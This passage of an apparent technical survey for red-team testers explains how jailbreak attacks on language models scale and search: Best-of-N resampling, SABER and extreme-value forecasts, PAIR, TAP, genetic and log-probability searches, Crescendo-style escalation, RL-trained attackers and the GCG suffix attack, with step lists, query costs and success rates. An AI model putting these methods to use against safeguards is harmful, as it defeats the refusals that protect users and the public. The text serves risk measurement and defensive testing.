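where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Ten times as many attempts multiply the unbroken share by 10^(−α). With α = 0.5 that is about 0.32, and in the table the unbroken share indeed falls from 22% at 1,000 attempts to 7% at 10,000.

For a single goal, the chance that all K attempts fail shrinks exponentially with K. The average of this chance over all goals shrinks much more slowly, because the easy goals are achieved early and the hard ones remain. After K attempts, the remaining goals are mostly those whose success probability per attempt, p, is below about 1/K. If p follows a beta distribution, the share of all goals in that range is proportional to K^(−α).

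### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Experiments on jailbreaks first drew attention to this pattern. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that randomly changes the letters and capitalization of a harmful request, sends it, and repeats with new changes until a reply counts as harmful or N attempts have run out. They used 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark and manually checked the replies that their automatic judge had flagged.

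With 10,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests against OpenAI's GPT-4o, 78% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending each request once, unchanged, worked on 0.6% of requests for the Claude model and none for Gemini. Much of the success came within the first 100 attempts, which were enough for 41% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for 50% against GPT-4o at a cost of $9.

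Over 500 attempts, randomly changing the request raised the success rate to between 3.5 and 22 times that of repeating it unchanged, depending on the model. So p depends on the combination of goal, target, attack and judge, and a different attack on the same goals has different values of p.

Hughes and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the attack success rate (ASR) fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts, N. When the ASR is near 100%, this logarithm is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 text attempts predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though it underestimated the ASR for the models that were easiest to break.

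Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the power law using the same data. On each individual request, the attack's failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate across requests follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. The beta distribution is one case, with b = α. For one model in the Hughes data, Llama 3 8B, the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request to that model within the budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the decline.

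Results on newer models mostly cover fewer attempts and different attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every goal had the same 4.7% chance of success per attempt, ASR@100 would be 99%, so the goals must have differed greatly in difficulty.

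The success rate against its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, depended on the environment, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Developers did not yet routinely publish such figures by mid-2026. A later VentureBeat comparison lists rates at several numbers of attempts for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and a single score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but no published injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models.

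### Estimating success at 1,000 attempts from 100

Making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 goals takes up to 1.6 million queries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a cheaper method called SABER, which relies on the beta distribution:

1. Make n attempts at every goal and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most likely, allowing for the luck in each count.
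3. Take the share of goals still unbroken after n attempts and multiply it by (n/N)^α to get the share unbroken after N.

The second step is the main improvement on the obvious method, which uses each goal's observed success rate as its p. That method assigns p = 0 to a goal with no successes in 100 attempts, which implies that further attempts will never succeed, so it underestimates future success.

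Feng and colleagues tested SABER on HarmBench with three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per goal, it predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Its largest error was for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. In one set of tests, cutting the number of goals from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

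Success grows faster when α is higher. The paper's remark that a small α means rapid growth is backwards. Growth rates also differ between attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th.

A beta distribution implies that every goal is eventually achieved. Feng and colleagues also give a version in which a share π of goals has p = 0, perhaps because a filter always blocks them, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. π is hard to estimate because 100 attempts at a goal with p = 1 in 100,000 will almost always all fail, just as they would if p were 0.

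### Forecasting the worst of many different queries

SABER deals with repeated attempts at a known list of goals. Before a release, a developer also has to worry about millions of different queries, each with a small chance of drawing out a harmful reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the highest of those chances from a much smaller sample of queries, using extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

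One forecasting method estimates, for each test query, the probability p that the query produces the harmful behaviour, and converts p to a score, −log(−log p). It then plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line to a share of 1 in n forecasts the highest p among n queries.

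On this line, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the factor is 0.6 and the worst of 100 queries has a p of 1 in a million. Then p would be about 1 in 4,000 for the worst of 1,000 queries, 0.7% for the worst of 10,000, and 5% for the worst of 100,000. A test of 100 queries would almost certainly have produced no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler forecast based on a log-normal curve.

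Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute with access to the model's log-probabilities, but it misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The team did not test deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the sample, or attackers who adapt.

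The forecast did worse in later tests on real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, scored toxic prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tried. They trace its errors to several sources. Random noise affects every model in the same way and usually pushes the forecast up. A tail that bends away from a straight line can push it in either direction. The most worrying error for a red team occurs when a rare kind of prompt has much higher scores than the rest but is missing from the sample. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low.

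Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its worst failures follow the line used to forecast them. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The method is useful to developers but not to outside testers, who have to test the model as it is.

### When growth turns exponential

A power law depends on having some goals with p close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, study an attack that removes such goals by adding text to a harmful request to weaken the model's refusal. They call this prompt injection, although the attacker is the user and the result is a jailbreak.

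Their result rests on three assumptions. First, each prompt and its hidden context fix a chance of a safe reply, and repeated replies are independent given that chance. Second, across all prompts this chance has an upper limit, which they write as e^(−μ). Third, the share of prompts within a small fraction ε of the limit shrinks in proportion to ε^ν. For large K it follows that

unbroken share ≈ constant × K^(−ν) × e^(−μK)

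If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, the limit is 1 and μ is 0, which leaves only the power law. If the added text gives even the safest prompt a fixed chance of failure, μ is above 0 and the exponential part eventually dominates. If that chance is 1% per attempt, at most about 0.004% of goals would remain unmet after 1,000 attempts.

To explain why added text might have this effect, the team borrowed a model from the physics of disordered magnets. In it, replies are strings of two symbols that form groups of similar strings, some of which count as unsafe. The added text pulls replies towards the unsafe groups. Some prompts stay nearly safe if the pull is weak, but none do if it is strong. The team chose this set-up because they could solve it mathematically, so it shows a possible mechanism rather than how real language models write.

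In experiments, the attack success rate against the small open model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct clearly departed from a power law as the number of attempts grew. The rate against a stronger model, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) explains the exponential part differently. Any real test has a finite list of goals, one of which is the hardest. Once K is large enough to break nearly all the others, the curve shows the chance that this last goal is still unbroken, which falls exponentially with K. When Biroli took random subsets of 400 harmful requests, the exponential part began later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

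This makes the experiments of Halder and colleagues harder to interpret, though it doesn't contradict their theorem. If the added text raises every p, fewer attempts would be needed to reach the point where only the hardest goal is left, so both explanations predict a similar curve on a short list of goals. Repeating the experiments with the added text on much longer lists would help distinguish the two explanations. Biroli's tests used random noise instead of added text.

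Biroli also disputes the power law. On one small open model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, without leveling off. In his model, the logarithm of p is roughly normally distributed across goals, so very hard goals are rarer than a beta distribution implies.

### From 100 queries per goal to 10,000

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts at each of 200 goals and breaks 120 of them, while an attacker can make 10,000 attempts at each. If the judge scored those 120 successes correctly, the attacker will almost certainly break the same goals. Even for a goal the tester broke only once, the success probability per attempt, p, is probably at least 0.0005 (the lower 95% limit), which would give the attacker a 99% chance. The tester can therefore report an ASR@10,000 of at least about 60%.

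The tester can say very little about any one of the other 80 goals. By the rule of three, p could be as high as 3%, in which case the attacker is almost certain to succeed. If p is 1 in 10,000, the tester would see no success 99% of the time, but the attacker would still have a 63% chance of succeeding. p could also be 0, in which case the attacker never succeeds.

The tester can say more about the goals as a group. If success rates across the goals follow a beta distribution with α = 0.4, the share of unbroken goals should fall from 40% at 100 attempts to 40% × 100^(−0.4), or 6.3%, at 10,000, which puts ASR@10,000 at about 94%. This estimate needs a wide margin because it extrapolates a hundredfold, while the longest forecasts in Feng and colleagues' main results extrapolated twentyfold, from 50 attempts to 1,000.

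Biroli tested a hundredfold gap on two small open models. The beta forecast of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other, while his own method was off by a factor of about 1.2. But he fitted his method to 300 replies for each of 100 variations of a request, or 30,000 queries per goal. That is more than the attacker has, so a tester with 100 queries cannot achieve the same accuracy with his method.

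If Biroli is right about the hardest goals, the true figure would be above 94%. Goals that no number of attempts can achieve would lower it. If 40 of the 80 goals not yet achieved are impossible, ASR@10,000 can't exceed 80%, and the tester's data could hardly rule that out. The forecast also covers only an attacker who repeats the tester's procedure. An attacker who learns from the replies or switches to a better method could succeed more often.

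If the tester can run more queries, they are best used on the 80 goals that no attempt has yet achieved. Trying a random ten of these 10,000 times each would take up to 100,000 queries, five times as many as the original test, but it would directly measure how many of the ten can be achieved within that many attempts. If the tester has access to the model's internals, the sampling method of Angell and colleagues could do this with far fewer queries for any fixed prompt.

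## How black-box attacks search, and what they achieve

The formulas for repeated attempts describe an attacker who ignores the replies, as in best-of-N jailbreaking. Most black-box attacks use each reply to choose the next query, so they usually need fewer queries. They differ mainly in what they learn from a reply and in how they divide the query budget between trying new ideas and improving old ones.

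### Fixed templates

A template is a block of text with a gap for the harmful request. The attacker fills the gap, sends the result and moves on to the next goal, so each template uses one query per goal.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) tested ten popular jailbreak templates from a website for sharing them on 100 harmful requests. The average template worked on 56% of the requests to the open model Vicuna, 20% to GPT-3.5 and 3% to GPT-4. None worked on Llama-2 or two early Claude models. The templates also contain distinctive phrases that a filter could catch.

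A template written for a particular target can do much better. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, refined a template rule by rule against GPT-3.5 Turbo until it succeeded on all 50 of their test requests. The same template succeeded on 28% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and none to GPT-4o, but a version rewritten for GPT-4o reached 72%. The count of one query per goal excludes the queries used to write the template.

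Anthropic's interface let users supply the first words of the model's reply. Combining this feature with the template succeeded on all 50 requests against every Claude model the team tried, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack took up to 10 tries per request on Claude 2.0 and up to 100 on Claude 2.1, where the judge wrongly counted some replies as successes.

### Refinement by an attacker model

Chao and colleagues automated the rewriting. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), works as follows:

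1. An attacker model reads the goal and writes a prompt.
2. The target replies, with no memory of earlier prompts.
3. A judge scores the reply.
4. If the attack failed, the attacker model reads the prompt, the reply and the score, notes what to improve, and writes a new prompt.

Each round uses one query to the target and also requires running the attacker model and the judge. The team ran 30 separate chains of up to three rounds, so each goal took at most 90 queries to the target. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the 100 goals against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2.1.

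PAIR's successful attacks on GPT-4 took 23.7 queries on average. If it used all 90 queries on every goal where it failed, it averaged about 58 queries per goal overall, or about 120 for each jailbreak it found.

Most successes came in the first or second round, and longer chains added little. Chains of more than 50 rounds did worse because the attacker model began to repeat itself. The choice of attacker model also mattered. Against Vicuna, the open model Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests and GPT-3.5 on 69%, possibly because GPT-3.5's own safety training interfered.

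The judge in these tests was Llama Guard, an open safety classifier that the team chose because it raised few false alarms. On a sample labelled by three experts, it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. If Llama Guard missed a similar share during the attacks, PAIR often kept searching after it had already succeeded, and its true success rates were higher than those reported.

### Tree search with pruning

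Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR in two ways. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), writes several versions of each prompt and drops the weak ones. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes it as a beam search, which means that only a fixed number of candidates survive each round. One round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes four new versions of every surviving prompt.
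2. An evaluator model removes versions that no longer ask for the original goal. This costs no queries to the target.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. The ten best-scoring prompts survive.

With ten rounds, the search could send up to 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 queries if step 2 removed nothing. In practice it stopped much earlier on most targets. Mehrotra and colleagues compared it with PAIR on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge:

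| Target | TAP success | TAP queries per goal | PAIR success | PAIR queries per goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

Further tests on GPT-4 Turbo separated the effects of the two changes. Full TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with 22.5 queries each. Without branching, success fell to 48% even though the attack used more queries. Without the off-topic check, the attack used 55.4 queries per request and succeeded on 72%. The team attributes the lower success to off-topic prompts, which can take all ten surviving places and push out the useful ones.

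When Llama Guard filtered GPT-4o's replies, TAP needed roughly three times as many queries, 50 per goal, but still succeeded on 96% of goals.

### Three ways to spend 20 queries

Suppose a tester has 20 queries for one goal. The best way to use them depends on why attacks fail, as two invented cases show.

In the first case, only one opening idea in five can work, however often the attacker rewrites the prompt. A first prompt based on a workable idea succeeds 25% of the time, and each rewrite succeeds 50% of the time. In the second case, every idea can work, but the first prompt succeeds only 1% of the time, its first rewrite 2%, the next 3%, and so on.

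| How the attacker spends 20 queries | Most ideas are dead ends | Every rewrite helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 independent tries | 64% | 18% |
| One refinement of 20 steps | 20% | 90% |
| 10 refinements of 2 steps | 74% | 26% |
| Tree: 10 openings, then 5 rewrites of the best 2 | 57% to 89% | 40% |

In the first case, an independent try succeeds 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% of the time, so the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The single long refinement relies on one idea, which has a 20% chance of being workable. Ten short refinements do better because they allow a second try at each workable idea.

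The tree's success rate depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge always recognises the workable ideas among ten refusals, the tree succeeds 89% of the time. If it picks two at random, the rate falls to 57%, which is worse than not using the replies at all.

PAIR's results look more like the first case, since most successes came early and long chains got stuck. But Chao and colleagues measured this mainly on Vicuna, an easy target. A tester can check whether the same pattern holds for another target by recording the round of each success.

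### Genetic search

Genetic search keeps a population of candidate attacks, scores them, and builds the next generation by combining and altering the best. *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) uses genetic search to find a single string of tokens that, when added to the end of many different requests, gets the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

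The search began with random strings. A separate model that compares meanings scored each string by how similar the target's replies were to an opening that agrees to the request. The best-scoring fifth of the strings were kept unchanged, and new strings replaced the rest. Each new string combined parts of two parents, with a few tokens changed at random.

Scoring one candidate took 50 queries, one for each of 50 randomly chosen requests. Over 100 generations, the search took 50,000 queries with 10 candidates per generation and 150,000 with 30. The finished string then needs only one query per request. The 50,000 queries average about 96 for each of the 520 requests in AdvBench, which is close to PAIR's maximum.

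The strings succeeded about 95% of the time against Vicuna-7B and 98% against Llama-2-7B on requests that the search had not used. These figures are probably much too high, because a reply counted as a success if it opened with the expected words and contained none of a few stock refusals. By that rule, 16.3% of requests to Llama-2 succeeded with no attack, while neither PAIR nor TAP exceeded 4% on it in the tests described above, which used stricter judges. In one of the paper's sample outputs, a request about poisoning a water supply produced advice on using crushed cucumber for pest control.

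Newer methods replace the random changes with changes a language model makes after reading what went wrong. Nasr and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write eight new candidates in each round, and they doubt that the exact evolutionary algorithm makes much difference. *EvoFlint* (2026) evolves plans for whole conversations. About a third of its new plans come from a model that has read the full transcript of a failed attempt. Others are free variations, combinations of phases from two plans, or plans written from scratch. The paper reports that full transcripts matter because summaries lose the wording that shows why an attack failed.

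*AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences against prompt injection, gives one reason why such searches need few queries. The search bases each change on a diagnosis of the last failure, rather than changing tokens at random, and it has to switch strategy when its recent changes stop helping.

The search can also change the attack method itself. *RedDarwin* (2026) turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs that a model could edit and run. The model revised each method using the target's replies, which improved 44 of the 47 and raised the average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. Old methods that fail against a new model may therefore need only some adjustment.

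A slightly higher success rate can require many more queries. *AgenticRed* (2026) used a similar search to design attack systems, then ran two of them against Claude Haiku 4.5. One, developed against the small model Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 44% of goals with 53 queries per success. The other, developed against Llama-2-7B, succeeded on 48% but needed 736 queries per success. An outsider who has to avoid a ban would choose the first, but a developer with free access to its own model could run both.

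### Random search guided by log-probabilities

An attacker who sees only the model's text output gets the same refusal whether the chance of compliance was one in a million or one in ten. Log-probabilities show the difference, so an attacker who has them can build up many small improvements before any attack succeeds.

Andriushchenko and colleagues added 25 tokens to the end of a request, which they had placed inside their template, and then repeated three steps:

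1. Change a few neighbouring tokens at a random position.
2. Query the target and read the log-probability that its reply begins with an agreeable word such as "Sure".
3. Keep the change if that number rose, and undo it otherwise.

Each step uses one query, which takes little compute because the attacker needs only the first token of the reply. The team allowed up to 10,000 steps and 10 restarts, but most requests needed only one restart.

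The template alone never worked on Llama-2-7B. Adding the search raised success to 50% of the 50 requests, and starting each search from a string that had already worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. The same combination raised success on GPT-4 Turbo from 28% to 96%.

The search could not make up for a poor template. R2D2 is an open model trained to resist attacks that add strings of tokens. Against it, the usual template with search succeeded on 12% of requests, while a different template succeeded on 90% without search.

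Providers can make this attack harder or rule it out. Anthropic did not give users log-probabilities for its Claude models, so the team could not run the search on them directly. OpenAI's models returned slightly different log-probabilities for identical queries, which made the search less efficient but did not stop it.

More recent tests show that the result also depends on the target's instructions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, built attacks on seven open models with their default settings, then sent the same attacks after adding a system prompt that gave the model a personality. With the log-probability attack on Llama-2-7B, success rose from 2% to 58% when the prompt described a conscientious character. Without an attack, none of the harmful requests worked under any personality.

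Park and colleagues tested five personalities against three kinds of attack, including PAIR. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. Some personalities also made attacks less successful, and one cut an attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. No personality was consistently safer. Testing a bare model could therefore overstate or understate the finished bot's vulnerability, which is another reason for the bookshop's testers to attack the finished bot.

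### Conversations that escalate

PAIR and TAP start a new conversation with every query, whereas a multi-turn attack continues the same one. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) introduced the best-known multi-turn attack, Crescendo. The attacker opens with a harmless question related to the goal, then refers back to the target's answers and asks for slightly more each time. No single message needs to state the harmful request, so a filter that checks users' messages one by one may not flag any of them.

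Each message counts as one query. *PsychoPass* (2026) allows eight turns and lets the attacker go back and rephrase after a refusal up to twice, so one conversation uses about ten queries. The attack ends early if a judge scores a reply at least 0.8 out of 1 for meeting the goal.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared Crescendo with four other multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. Each attack first ran with its original settings, up to 50 queries per goal. It then ran with at most 10 queries and no restarts. The team also counted successes in two ways, by the attack's own judge and by the agreement of three judges. The results for GPT-5 were:

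| Attack | 50 queries, own judge | 10 queries, own judge | 50 queries, three judges | 10 queries, three judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack ranks first in the first column but third when three judges have to agree, because most of its apparent lead came from a lenient judge. X-Teaming gained considerably from a larger budget because it can restart with a new strategy, while Crescendo gained almost nothing. Under the strictest conditions, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests to GPT-4o and 18.3% of requests to the newer GPT-5.

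The team then swapped parts between the attacks. How an attack writes its messages mattered most. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after reading the latest reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Having many strategies mattered less, since running Crescendo's single strategy repeatedly, with some randomness, eventually worked about as well as X-Teaming's list of different ones. An attack that combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's rules for retrying and restarting beat both originals on 19 of 21 target models.

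### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

All the attacks described so far search again for each new target or goal. Reinforcement learning moves most of that search into training. The attacker model is the policy, which determines how likely each possible attack is for a given goal. A reward scores the result of each attack, and an update adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely.

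Attacker models often find one trick and repeat it, as the Gopher attacker did when it put "invisible" in most of its questions. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tried to avoid this by training the attacker on many goals at once. The attacker was Qwen3-8B, an ordinary small model with its safety training intact. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a marking scheme for the judge. This produced 36,220 training inputs.

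The reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output too garbled to use. The update method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several attacks for the same input, then makes those that earned more than the group's average reward more likely and the others less likely.

Training the attacker with three passes over the inputs, the best setting the team found, takes about 109,000 queries to the target for each attack in a group, so groups of eight would take about 870,000. After training, the attacker uses one query per attack for a new goal.

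Training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.9% to 85% on goals it had trained on, and from 20.9% to 29.4% on goals it had never seen. The targets were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

The gain on new goals is modest, and the scores are not directly comparable with those on familiar goals because a language model judged the familiar goals, while fixed detection programs judged the new ones. Some new goals scored zero before and after training because the step that prepared the inputs had changed the goal into something the detector did not look for. Another version of the attacker, trained only against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on the new goals.

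The untrained model's successful attacks were, on average, slightly more varied than the trained model's. An extra reward for variety helped in some runs and ruined others. When the team trained on a single goal with the detector itself as the reward, the attacker more often learned to exploit the detector, so the broad set of goals probably helped prevent this.

*Red-Bandit* (2025) trains several attack styles separately, then uses queries during the test to learn which works best on the target. It has to try each style enough times to tell them apart, so its advantage over an earlier trained attacker depends on having enough queries. The styles it chooses also give the tester a rough idea of the target's weaknesses.

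Training an attacker for whole conversations is harder because it may get feedback on whether it succeeded only at the end. *Automatic LLM Red Teaming* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) provides more frequent feedback by scoring harm token by token, and splits the attacker's decisions between a higher and a lower level.

### When the attacker is weaker than the target

The success of these methods also depends on the model that writes the attacks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025, revised February 2026) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They removed the safety training from 22 open models, using about 1,500 harmful examples, so that none would refuse to attack. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion-based method on 50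 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries each.

The team measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. For a fixed target, success followed an S-shaped curve in the gap between the two scores. The median curve is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

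where logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)). If both models score 60%, the predicted success rate is 31%. An attacker at 80% would succeed 71% of the time against a target at 60%, but an attacker at 60% would succeed only 8% of the time against a target at 80%.

A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models also predicted results for newer closed reasoning models that were not used to fit it. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, so heavy safety training can outweigh a gap in ability. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

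Panfilov and colleagues used the median curve to forecast how often human testers will succeed. They assumed a person is equivalent to a model scoring 89.8%. By the formula, that person would succeed on 31% of goals against a target with the same score, 11% against one scoring 95%, and 2% against one scoring 98%.

The forecast's direction is more believable than its numbers. The study included no human testers. The formula treats a person as a language model with a certain exam score, but people can reuse a trick on new goals over months, and they can use attacker models themselves. The exam is also a poor measure near its maximum score. A rise from 95% to 98% cuts the predicted success rate by almost four-fifths, although a few faulty questions could account for much of the difference in scores. The team acknowledges that a new attack method would shift the whole curve.

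Attacker models' success correlated most strongly with their scores on questions in social sciences such as psychology, and less strongly with their scores in science and engineering. This fits the idea that these attacks work by persuasion, but the evidence is weak because models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the rest.

The judge inside a PAIR attack mattered less than its usual cost suggests. With the same attacker, a stronger judge was better at picking the single best prompt but made almost no difference to whether any of the 25 tries succeeded. A tester who can send all 25 can therefore use a cheap judge during the attack and a better one for the final count.

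The same curve also applies when attackers improve. A deployed model's score stays fixed while new open models get better, so the deployed model becomes easier to break. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

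## How white-box attacks search, and what they achieve

A black-box attacker has to send a changed prompt to find out whether the change helped. An attacker who has the target's weights can also compute gradients, which estimate the effect of a change in advance. Gradients make image attacks easy but help much less with text attacks.

### Why gradients only suggest which tokens to swap

Pixel brightness can change by small amounts, so an attacker can follow the gradient to alter an image in many small steps. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) did this to images given to chatbots and could make the chatbots write harmful text that the team chose.

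An attacker can't change a token slightly, because the model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and most lists of numbers correspond to no token. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the current embedding, but swapping a token replaces that embedding with another that may be far away.

Attackers still use the gradient as a guide. They first define a loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to what they want. They represent each position in the text as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient g of the loss with respect to this vector also has one entry per token, and replacing token a with token b should change the loss by about g_b − g_a. *Faster-GCG* (2024) calls this a first-order estimate. If the entries are 0.2 for the current token and −1.3 for a candidate, the swap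 should lower the loss by about 1.5. The actual drop may be much smaller, or the loss may rise, so the attacker has to run the model to check.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The best-known attack of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request and improves the suffix one token at a time. The loss is

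L = −log p(agreeable opening | request and suffix)

The agreeable opening accepts the request and repeats it. A model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to comply. The opening repeats the request because a suffix that merely changed the subject could also make the model begin with "Sure". The loss is the negative natural log of the probability that the model writes this opening, so it is 4.6 at a probability of 1% and 0.7 at 50%.

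Each step of the search works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for the one-hot vector at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the lowest gradient entries, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random. Each gives a candidate suffix that differs from the current one by one token.
4. Run the target on all 512 candidates and compute their true losses.
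5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss.

Zou and colleagues ran the attack for 500 steps. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps at each step. The gradient narrows these down to 5,120, and the attack then corrects for the gradient's errors by measuring the actual loss for a sample of those swaps.

*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) traces GCG to two earlier methods. HotFlip replaced a token with the one that had the best gradient value. AutoPrompt tested several candidates, but all at one position chosen in advance. GCG's candidates can be at any position. With the same number of candidates per step, this small change raised the success rate for making Llama-2-7B write an exact harmful sentence from 3% with AutoPrompt to 57% with GCG.

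When any compliant answer counted as a success, GCG succeeded on 99% of harmful requests against Vicuna-7B and 56% against Llama-2-7B. Zou and colleagues also searched for one suffix that would work on many requests, by summing the gradients and losses for up to 25 of them. Against Llama-2, this suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests. Searches tailored to a single request succeeded less often, so many of those that failed probably missed a suffix that would have worked.

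The gradient may contribute less to GCG than the method's name implies. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) compared GCG with a greedy search that chose candidates without a gradient. With the same starting point and the same numbers of steps and candidates, GCG did not do significantly better. The comparison was part of a study of why GCG fails against SecAlign, a defence that trains models to ignore injected instructions, so the result may not hold for easier targets. It is consistent, though, with the success of random search with log-probabilities, which needs no gradient.

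### What one search costs

A full GCG search for one goal evaluates 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates and computes 500 gradients. Each evaluation takes less compute than an ordinary query because the target doesn't generate a reply.

In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) timed GCG against Llama-2-7B on one A100 graphics processor. A step took 9.2 seconds and about 202 trillion floating-point operations (FLOPs). At that rate, 500 steps take 77 minutes and about 10^17 FLOPs.

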